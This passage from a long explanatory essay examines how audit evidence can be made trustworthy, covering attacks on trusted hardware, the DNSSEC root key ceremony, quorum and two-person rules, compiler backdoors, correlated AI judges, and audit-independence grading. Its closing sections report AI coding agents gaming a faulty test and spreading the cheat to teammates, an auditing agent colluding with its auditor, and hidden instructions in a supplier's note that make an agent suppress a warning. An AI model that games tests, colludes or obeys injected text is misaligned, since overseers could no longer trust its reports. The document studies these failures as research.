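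| Mior | 2026 | Control of the server's software | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on AMD SEV-SNP | None |

KU Leuven, the researchers' university, is the source for the price of Battering RAM, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* is the source for the price of WireTap. Both attacks worked on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail worked on the type in current servers.

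For an auditor, a forged attestation is worse than a leak. A leak exposes the data on one machine, but someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report that an unprotected computer is running the approved recorder. The TEE.fail researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's checks with the highest trust status, according to the forum overview *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

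Intel and AMD both replied that they had not promised to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gave limited secrecy and no integrity protection against someone with physical access, as it had stated in 2021. It declined to issue an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, but recommended a stronger integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for either attack on its chips. These replies are consistent with the makers' technical documents, but harder to reconcile with the usual reason for buying the technology, which is to protect data even from the cloud provider.

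The 2026 attacks weakened the makers' position further. The processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, exploited this to give a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. The rogue machine then obtained a valid attestation report. They say even Intel's stronger integrity mode would not prevent this forgery.

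*Mior* (2026) describes an attack that needs no interposer. A cloud provider's malicious control software could read and modify protected virtual machines on AMD's chips or forge valid attestation reports for them. Excluding physical attacks from scope therefore doesn't address it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers both Mior and Skyfall, another attack that exposes data on the same AMD technology.

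### Revoking a chip's key

If a chip maker learns that an attestation key has leaked, it can add the key to a revocation list, and verifiers that consult the list will reject new reports signed with that key. Faulty software is easier to deal with because the measurements cover the machine's built-in software and the enclave's software image, so verifiers can refuse any version with a known flaw. But according to the forum overview, an update cannot repair Intel's memory encryption.

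Revocation also depends on somebody reporting the leak. Researchers tell the maker when they extract a key, but a thief has good reason not to. If the maker cannot tell which keys have leaked, it has the same problem DigiNotar had. It can either leave the leaked keys in use or revoke a whole line of processors, which would cut off every honest customer who owns one.

Revoking a key also casts doubt on older records. Suppose the maker revokes the key of the payments company's recorder in October. A log entry dated March may be genuine, or a thief may have forged it in September and backdated it. A witness's checkpoint from March would show that the entry already existed then. But that proves the entry is genuine only if the key leaked after March, and often nobody will know when it leaked.

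### The owner of the building

An interposer is useful only to someone who can open the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that installing theirs takes one brief visit, after which the attack runs entirely in software. They list as possible attackers data-centre staff and contractors, people who handle the machine in transit, and authorities who can compel access. The owner of the building is best placed to install one, and in a rented data centre that is the cloud provider.

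This arrangement suits the payments company's customers fairly well. They most need protection from the cloud account's owner, who rents the server and may never have seen it. To tamper with the recorder, the owner would need an accomplice at the cloud provider or some other way into its machines. If the company moved the recorder to its own server room, the owner could attack the hardware directly with $159 worth of parts, so the same chip running the same software would be much weaker evidence.

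The owner could also buy a server with the same type of chip as the cloud provider's, attack that one in private and present its forged report as the recorder's. An audit firm that accepts any genuine chip of that type would not notice.

A verifier therefore needs to know where the machine is and who controls it, as well as which chip it contains. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust devices on its own premises but not identical devices owned by others, and can restrict its trust to particular machines. Intel likewise advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. It adds that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. A regulator could use this to require that the recorder run in the cloud provider's building.

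Apple, unlike the chip makers, designed its original system to withstand physical attackers too. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, then inspects it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also assumes that some attack may succeed, so requests reach the servers without identifying the user, and another company runs a relay that hides the user's internet address. Someone who has compromised one server therefore cannot steer a chosen person's requests to it. This would not help the payments company, because an attacker can falsify its log by compromising the one machine that records it.

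The inspections are only as reliable as the people who carry them out. Apple has hired an independent auditor to examine whether its controls on preparing these servers worked, so users have to trust the auditor too.

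## Can people and institutions be the last link?

A chain that ends with one person fails if that person is dishonest or careless. Institutions usually deal with this by dividing the power among several people, so that fraud needs accomplices, and by letting others watch. One of the most open examples is the signing ceremony for the root key of the internet's domain name system. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the ceremony and publishes its rules.

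### The root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. An attacker who forges an answer can send users to the wrong machine, so an extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures. The key for .com signs the key for example.com, and the key for the root, the top of the naming system, signs the key for .com. No higher key signs the root key, so the computers that check the signatures, called resolvers, hold a copy of its public half. The whole chain therefore depends on the people who guard the secret half.

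The ceremony key signs only the list of keys that are valid for the root. The company Verisign signs the root's contents with its own key, and each ceremony normally approves Verisign's keys for about three months. The custodians at the ceremony therefore vouch for Verisign's keys but not for what Verisign later signs with them.

### Sites, safes and roles

The secret key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign data without revealing the key. An ICANN affiliate runs them as part of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Each of the two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, is equipped to do the job alone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires each barrier to be harder to force than the one outside it. It also applies the easiest-path rule to buildings, advising against doors and locks much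 weaker than the walls around them.

Inside the ceremony room is a cage with two safes. One holds the signing devices. The other holds deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate them. Nobody may be alone in the room or the cage. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for a signing:

| Role | Number | What they hold or do | Outsider? |
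|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Runs the ceremony and holds a guard key that every deposit box needs | No |
| Internal witness | 2 | Check that the administrator follows the script | No |
| Safe controller | 2 | Each know the combination of a different safe | No |
| Crypto officer | 3 of 7 | Each hold the other key to one deposit box | Yes |
| System administrator | 1 | Holds the codes for programming the door locks and alarms | No |

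IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* also lists an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign. IANA tries to have a fourth crypto officer present in case one of the three cannot do the job.

The crypto officers are custodians from the internet's technical community, and each site has its own seven. They have no ties to ICANN or Verisign, and no contract requires them to attend. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one custodian describes checking seals and serial numbers as well as holding a key.

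IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publicly sets every card's PIN to 11223344, so the protection comes from the difficulty of reaching the cards. Seven more outsiders hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it. They keep their shares in places such as bank deposit boxes and prove once a year that they still have them. The encrypted backups stay at the two sites, so five of these people could not sign anything by themselves.

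### A signing ceremony

A normal ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. Staff prepare a script that sets out every step, and publish it.
2. The safe controllers open the safes. The administrator and each custodian use their two keys to open that custodian's box.
3. Three custodians' cards go into the signing device, one at a time, to activate it.
4. Staff load a file with Verisign's next keys. Either Verisign's representative reads out the file's hash for the room to compare, or the software checks that the file follows from Verisign's last request.
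5. The device signs nine lists of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so the slots overlap.
6. Staff switch the device off, seal everything in numbered bags and return the bags to the safes.

Members of the public, including journalists, can attend the ceremonies as witnesses, and others can watch a livestream. An outside firm also audits the operation. IANA (2026) reports that the audit for the period ending 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without exceptions. That record could also mean that the auditor isn't strict enough, but outsiders can compare the ceremonies with the scripts themselves.

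Outside witnesses can see much less between ceremonies. IANA recommends keeping security-camera footage from these periods for at least six months but does not count it as audit information, and the building's operator may run the cameras. The entry logs are better protected because copies also go to an outside monitoring company. If the site loses contact with that company, staff must treat this as an intrusion.

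### A way around the custodians

The custodians cannot sign anything without staff, who control the doors, the safes and the guard key, but staff might be able to sign without the custodians. Because people lose keys and die, IANA has one procedure for forcing open a deposit box when a custodian's key is unavailable, and another for a safe whose combination is lost. If an administrator, an internal witness and both safe controllers conspired, they could drill three boxes, take out the cards and enter the published PIN.

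The four IANA staff members would leave broken locks, torn bags and records of an unauthorised entry, with some of those records already held by the monitoring company. The outside custodians would see the damage by the next ceremony. They are therefore better at detecting misuse by IANA's own staff than at preventing it. They would prevent it only if at least one of the four were honest.

### Quorum arithmetic

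A quorum is the number of people, out of a larger group, who must agree before an action takes effect. Suppose each of seven custodians is corrupt with probability 5%, independently of the others. Nobody has measured the true figure. The chance that exactly *j* of them are corrupt is

C(7, *j*) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁷⁻ʲ

where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of seven. For three people this is 35 × 0.000125 × 0.8145, or 0.36%. Adding the chances of four, five, six and seven gives 0.38%, so a corrupt quorum of three would turn up about once in 270 such groups. A single custodian would be corrupt once in 20.

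As with witnesses, requiring more custodians raises the risk that too few will be available. The last column below assumes that each custodian is unavailable 10% of the time, again independently of the others.

| Custodians required, out of 7 | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Chance of a lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.00001% | 15% |
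| 7 | Under 0.0000001% | 52% |

A quorum of three suits a key that somebody has to use every quarter. IANA can require five for the backup shares because they may never be needed. The spare site makes a complete lockout far less likely, but it also gives an attacker a choice of two groups of custodians, so the chance that at least one group contains a corrupt quorum roughly doubles, to 0.75%.

These figures assume that each custodian is corrupted independently. If three of the seven work for the same employer, and there is a 5% chance that the employer corrupts all three together, the chance of a corrupt quorum rises from 0.38% to about 5%. If only two share an employer, it rises to 1.2%. This is why IANA requires the custodians to come from separate organisations.

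Separate employers do not protect against pressure on everyone at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance a government or criminal group compels all seven to cooperate. The chance of a corrupt quorum is then 1.4%, and requiring all seven signatures would only lower it to 1%. Both of IANA's sites are in the United States, so one government could seize either. A draft review of IANA's work in 2025 raised the idea of moving one of them across the Pacific or the Atlantic.

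### The jammed safe and the closed airports

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony, staff doing routine maintenance in El Segundo found that they could not open one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said that the fault did not endanger the contents. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, announced the delay and said that the ceremony might move to Culpeper. A move would have required a different group of custodians at short notice, because nobody may serve both sites.

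Repair work began on the Friday morning. Davies (2020) reported in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that by Saturday evening, Greenwich time, staff had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock. The ceremony was due to start at midnight, about three days late. The delay did no harm because the new signatures were for the quarter starting in April. No quorum rule could have helped, because the same lock kept every custodian out.

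The next ceremony, in April 2020, had a more serious problem because the pandemic had stopped the custodians from travelling. Without new signatures, resolvers that check the root would have begun rejecting its answers in July, according to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain name industry. ICANN considered drilling out three deposit boxes, The Register (2020) reported, but February's trouble with the safe made that less attractive. Instead, four custodians sent their keys to ICANN, and staff were to stand in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*.

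This kept the system running, but the quorum was a formality that day because ICANN's employees held the custodians' keys as well as their own. The protection came from the sealed bags, the published script and the people watching online. The independent model, which gave a 0.02% chance of a lockout with a quorum of three, did not account for an event that kept nearly everyone at home.

IANA planned to produce signatures for nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when the custodians could travel again. Its rules normally forbid signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. A revision dated 7 April, about two weeks before the ceremony, lets IANA make extra signatures if it has reason to fear that it will miss later ceremonies, but it must hold them back until they are within 180 days of expiring. Executives at both IANA and Verisign must approve.

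### The key change of October 2026

The same difficulties delayed the replacement of the root key. IANA had replaced it only once before, in 2018, a year later than planned. It began preparing the next change in 2020, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish group of network operators, but the custodians could not travel that year or the next. IANA generated a new key in 2023, abandoned it because the signing devices were reaching the end of their supported life, and generated another in 2024. The outgoing key had been signing for eight years, although IANA estimates a root key's useful life at five.

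IANA published the new key in the root on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before trusting it, which gives people time to notice a false one. ICANN said before the change that more than 95% of the resolvers reporting their status had adopted the new key. A resolver that checks signatures but has only the old key would reject genuine answers after the change, and its users would lose access to websites.

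The change took place on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 Greenwich time. Four days later ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN had received reports that the change affected some systems and was still assessing them. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Under IANA's procedure, ICANN can postpone or reverse the change until the revocation, but not afterward.

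### Two people for ordinary changes

Few companies could hold a filmed ceremony for every software update. Ordinary change control uses two less demanding rules, both in NIST's catalogue of security controls. Separation of duties, as in Clark and Wilson's model, gives different steps of a job to different people. Dual authorisation requires two people to approve the same step.

| NIST control | What it requires | At the payments company |
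|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Divide duties so that abusing one's access takes an accomplice | Whoever grants deployment rights does not run the audit |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Control who can change the system, with an option requiring two qualified people | Two engineers approve each new version |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs from alteration, with an option requiring two people to move or delete them | Two directors approve any deletion |

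The AU-9 option would have hindered Nickolas Sharp, who changed Ubiquiti's log retention without help. But NIST leaves both two-person options out of its standard sets of controls, even the set for the most sensitive systems, so an organisation has to choose to add them. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also says that organisations should not require two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response. A thief could try to use that exception by passing off a change as an emergency.

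A two-person rule can delay urgent repairs, and a company with three engineers may not have enough people to separate the duties. Such companies often let one person do both jobs and have the log reviewed afterwards. That is reasonable if someone else does the review and the first person cannot alter the log.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The law can require a company to keep records that it would rather not have. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records have to help people identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the records must also include details such as when each use started and ended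 and who checked the result.

Both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An authority can demand them. Breaking these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but earlier that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts.

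The Act does not require a witness or a hash chain for these logs, so a company can comply by auditing itself. The fine gives its managers a reason not to tamper, but only if they think someone might find out. The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is also short. The first of Fina's unauthorised certificates went unnoticed for more than eighteen months, so a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the relevant entries a year before the certificate was discovered.

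### When the screen is wrong

Approval by several people adds little protection if they all rely on the same false information. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large store of ether in a wallet that could move funds only with several people's signatures. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets, but the transaction changed the program controlling the store and gave thieves control of it. The thieves took about $1.5 billion within minutes, and the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

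Bybit's signers had used a website run by another company, Safe. Investigators found that the thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the code that the website sent to Bybit. The page showed the expected transfer while passing different data to the signers' devices. About two minutes after the theft, the thieves replaced the altered code with a clean version. Copies of the altered code survived in the signers' browsers and in a public web archive, neither of which the thieves controlled.

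The signers did not need to be corrupt, and a larger quorum might not have helped, since more people would have looked at the same page. This was a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent checks fail for the same reason. The signing devices were separate from the website, but they showed the transaction in a form that was hard to read. The root ceremony's spoken hash addresses this danger because it comes from a person at Verisign as well as from the computer on the table. At the payments company, each approver could calculate the new version's hash on their own machine before signing.

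### Approval by habit

People also approve requests without examining them, especially when the requests are frequent and nearly always harmless. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accept 93% of its requests for permission. The company gave this as a reason to automate some of the decisions, since people who see so many requests stop paying close attention.

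A careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were sensible, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. The important figure is how many harmful requests people approve, which a company can measure by occasionally inserting a bad change on purpose and seeing whether anyone stops it.

Adding another approver may not help much. Suppose a tired engineer at the payments company misses four out of five bad changes. If two such engineers read each change separately, both will miss a bad one 64% of the time. If the second approves just because a trusted colleague did, the figure stays at 80%, although the log shows two approvals. The company would probably do better to require approval only for changes that could do serious damage. The root custodians have an advantage because they normally meet only a few times a year and follow a script that requires them to check each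 seal.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

A company usually pays its outside auditor and supplies most of the evidence, even though an outside auditor is supposed to be harder to fool than a colleague. Wirecard, a German payments company, said it had €1.9 billion in bank accounts managed by a trustee in Asia. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade. In June 2020, two Philippine banks said that documents showing they held the money were false. EY refused to approve the latest statements, and Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

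The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself. Whoever forged the balances could also forge the evidence for them. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud designed to deceive investors and auditors. That may be so, but auditors ordinarily ask banks to confirm balances, and this check matters most when the client is lying.

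It is harder to say how much the fees mattered. An auditor who distrusts a client's documents may lose the client, whereas one who accepts them usually suffers nothing, because most clients are honest. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. The fine was tiny compared with the missing money, though the ban probably cost EY more than the fine did.

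Some auditors are more independent than others of the companies they check, and someone other than the client could choose and pay them. But a regulator's own inspector would have made the same mistake by accepting the same screenshots. To check whether the payments company's log is complete, the auditor should get the midnight hashes from the outside firm and the payment records from the banks, and compare both with what the company supplies.

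## Can a second, independent system be the last link?

An auditor who compares the payments company's log with the banks' records relies on the banks' computers being separate from the company's. More generally, a second system can repeat or check the first one's work, and people can investigate when the two disagree. Someone who wants to hide a change then has to corrupt both. How much harder that is depends on what the two systems have in common, which is often difficult to find out.

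### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, which the computer runs and hardly anyone reads. When two engineers at the payments company approve a new version, they read the source. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how an attacker could make that review worthless. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the trick when he accepted the Turing Award:

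1. He altered a compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for any user.
2. He added another alteration, so that whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it put both alterations back in.
3. He compiled this source and installed the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. He removed both alterations from the source.

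After that, anyone reading the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. Recompiling either from its clean source would still reproduce the backdoor. A witnessed log of the source code would not help, because the logged source does not contain the backdoor.

*Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023) describes running Thompson's original code, which he supplied, on a simulated 1970s machine. The code has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script. Around 1975, Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the altered compiler. The group noticed that something was wrong because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and they might not have noticed without the bug. They eventually ended up with a clean compiler, though Thompson says they never worked out what had happened.

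Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. He added that he could have hidden the same trick lower down, even in a processor's built-in code, where it would be harder still to find.

### Diverse double-compiling

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes how to detect this attack with a second compiler, an idea Henry Spencer had suggested in 1998. The method uses the suspect compiler (A), its published source code (S), and an unrelated compiler (T).

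1. Compile S with A, and check that the result is identical to A. This shows that A can reproduce itself. Thompson's compiler would normally pass this test too.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result B.
3. Compile S again, this time with B.
4. Compare the result with A, bit for bit.

B and A will normally look different, because different compilers translate the same source in different ways. But if S is A's source, they should produce the same output from the same input. A turns S into a copy of A, so B should too. If A contains hidden alterations that are absent from S, B lacks them, and the comparison in step 4 fails. A cannot interfere with steps 2 and 3 because nobody runs it there.

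T may contain backdoors, as long as they do not affect this compilation in the same way as A's. Wheeler recommends a compiler that other people wrote separately and that A has never compiled in any version, since A could have inserted something into it. A compiler older than A is better still, because its makers could hardly have prepared for A. The tester then needs a copy that is reliably that old, preferably from the original disks. Running the test on a different processor and operating system guards against tampering in the usual ones.

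Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small compiler, using the much larger gcc as T. But gcc had also compiled the first copy of tcc. If gcc had contained a backdoor aimed at tcc, it could have inserted the backdoor on both sides of the comparison, and the two sides would have matched. The demonstration shows that the method is practical, but it is weaker evidence that tcc was clean.

A match proves only that the binary corresponds to its source, and the source may contain a backdoor that no one has noticed. A mismatch can come from an attack, but also from a date stored in the binary, a different setting or an ordinary bug. Wheeler had to sort out problems with 8-bit values and one type of decimal constant.

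The method also depends on a complete change history of the source. An attacker could add malicious code to version 2 of a compiler and remove it from version 3. If people use version 2 to compile version 3, the malicious code can survive in version 3's binary. Someone who checked only the first and last versions of the source would miss it, so Wheeler advises repeating the test for every release, or at least periodically. A trusted organisation can publish hashes of the binaries it has checked so that not everyone has to repeat the test, and anyone who distrusts that organisation can ask another.

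### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Double-compiling is mainly a defence against sabotage. N-version programming, an older idea, uses separate systems to catch mistakes. Several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run, and another program, the voter, takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

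Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They used 27 versions, written separately by programmers at two universities. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that the versions were individually very reliable, but that several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what they had done in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

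Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If every input is equally hard, both fail on 0.01%. But if all the failures fall among the hardest tenth of inputs, each program fails on 10% of that tenth and both fail on 1% of it. That is 0.1% of all inputs, ten times as many.

Reliability engineers summarise this with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If the beta factor is 10% for the three programs above, all three will fail from a common cause on one input in 10,000, more than thirty times the rate predicted by assuming independence. Even at 1%, common causes would account for most of the majority's failures, so it is usually better to remove something the programs share than to add a fourth program.

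It is also very hard to prove by testing that the beta factor is small enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. If two programs must fail together less than once in a billion hours, a single test computer would need more than 100,000 years just to run for that long.

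Cost used to limit interest in N-version programming, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Now that AI writes code cheaply, people are trying it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But using one AI model to write three versions provides less diversity than using the programmers Knight and Leveson recruited.

### Nine judges, two votes

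Companies also use AI models to judge other models' work, and often combine several judges to make the verdict more reliable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel of nine is worth. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the newest. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

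A formula from survey statistics converts *n* reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective reviewers = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the reviewers' mistakes. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. Kohli measured 0.391, which gives

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18

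However many judges with this correlation somebody added, the total could never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, so a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than it appears. Some of these "mistakes" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences that also divided the human annotators, though Kohli found that this disagreement explained only a small part of the shortfall.

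Using different vendors' models helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though the full panel still outperformed each individual judge.

AI judges can also favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared four families of openly available models and found a bias of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. An AI auditor from the same family as the system it audits may therefore miss the same faults and be too lenient about the rest.

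### Three grades of independence

An auditor can be independent in one respect but not in another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence in three respects, each from 0 to 3. It uses the same scale whether the AI system is auditing or being audited.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two systems share | Who could still falsify the evidence unnoticed |
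|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The audited system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | The provider, before the records enter a witnessed log |
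| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with a right of access | No AI model, and no route by which the data arrive | Someone who can defeat the attested hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit gets 0 if the auditor runs the same model as the audited system and relies on that system's account of itself, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. This is similar to the easiest-path rule, because an attacker needs only one way to defeat the audit.

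Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with an AI agent that checks a company's purchases by comparing orders, invoices and delivery records and flagging mismatches. Four things might go wrong: a supplier's note could contain hidden instructions that make the agent suppress a warning, someone could submit a duplicate invoice with a different payee, an operator could rewrite the agent's log, or the agent and its AI auditor could secretly cooperate. The table gives the model's probability that an audit finds and reports each fault after the agent has missed it. The three grades are in the same order as the columns above.

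| Audit | Grades | Hidden instructions | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, unrelated systems, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, unrelated systems, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
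| Regulator's auditor, unrelated systems, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 5.9% comes from three assumptions. Each AI system misses 10% of faults, 90% of those misses have a cause that both systems share, and the internal team reports 60% of what its AI auditor finds. Under the first two, the auditor catches 9.9% of the faults that the agent missed, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. The zeros come from a fourth assumption, that the last two faults leave no usable trace in logs that the operator or provider can rewrite.

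Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these values rather than measuring them. If the shared proportion is between 80% and 95%, and the team reports between 40% and 80% of what its auditor finds, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out what the human auditors would find themselves, so none of these figures is an estimate for a real audit department. The zero for secret cooperation is also debatable, because signs of it might remain in ordinary logs that nobody had altered.

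Comparing the second and third audits is still useful. In the model, hiring an outside firm achieves little if the firm uses the same AI, while an internal team with unrelated systems does much better. Part of the improvement comes from an ordinary program that compares invoices with orders by fixed rules. The program shares no AI model with the agent, so text hidden in a supplier's note can't make it ignore a duplicate. But it can have the same wrong specification as the agent or receive the same incomplete data.

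The weakest-link rule can hide large differences between audits. The third audit and the regulator's auditor with rewritable logs both get an overall grade of 1, although one finds every kind of fault at least half the time and the other misses two kinds completely. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, not just the lowest.

### Shared blind spots or hard cases

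Ghanem and Al-Bander describe two responses to their paper in a revised version. Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn applied the grades to the company's own records and found that genuine evidence can be incomplete. Certisyn's system had stopped reading 74 web addresses at a size limit of about eight megabytes. The hashes of those partial readings were correct, and a witness could have countersigned them, but they did not cover the rest of the data. The revised method requires each important record to include a statement of what it covers.

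Taiko Toeda of the Tokyo company MOBIUS reran the calculations and challenged one of the main conclusions in a draft comment. In the original model, all reviewers that share a component with the audited system miss some of the same faults, so adding reviewers soon stops helping. Toeda pointed out that measuring pairs of reviewers cannot establish this, because reviewers might have no shared blind spots and just find some faults harder than others. Both explanations can give the same results for one or two reviewers but different results for more. In the table, reviewers include the audited system itself.

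| Reviewers | Chance that all miss a fault: shared blind spots | Chance that all miss a fault: varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted the point, and now call their figure for the shared blind spots an upper limit.

Kohli's results allow a rough test, because they cover nine judges at once. On average the judges were wrong 32% of the time. Fitting each explanation to that figure and to the correlation of 0.391 gives these predictions for the 1,000 questions:

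| | Shared blind spots | Varying difficulty | What Kohli found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine wrong | 158 | 47 | 51 |
| All nine right | 116 | 288 | 290 |

Varying difficulty fits far better. The calculation treats the judges as equally accurate, and judging sentences is a different task from auditing. Copies of a single model could also have real blind spots that judges from seven families do not. Still, the calculation suggests that extra reviewers from different families may keep finding new faults for longer than "two effective votes" implies, provided any one of them can raise the alarm.

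A majority vote would benefit much less, because when most models get a question wrong, adding more models only makes the wrong majority larger. Letting any one reviewer raise the alarm produces more false alarms. On 71% of the questions, at least one of Kohli's judges was wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model leaves out false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would score perfectly.

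### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Reviewers that start out independent may not stay independent once they see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI coding agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

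Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

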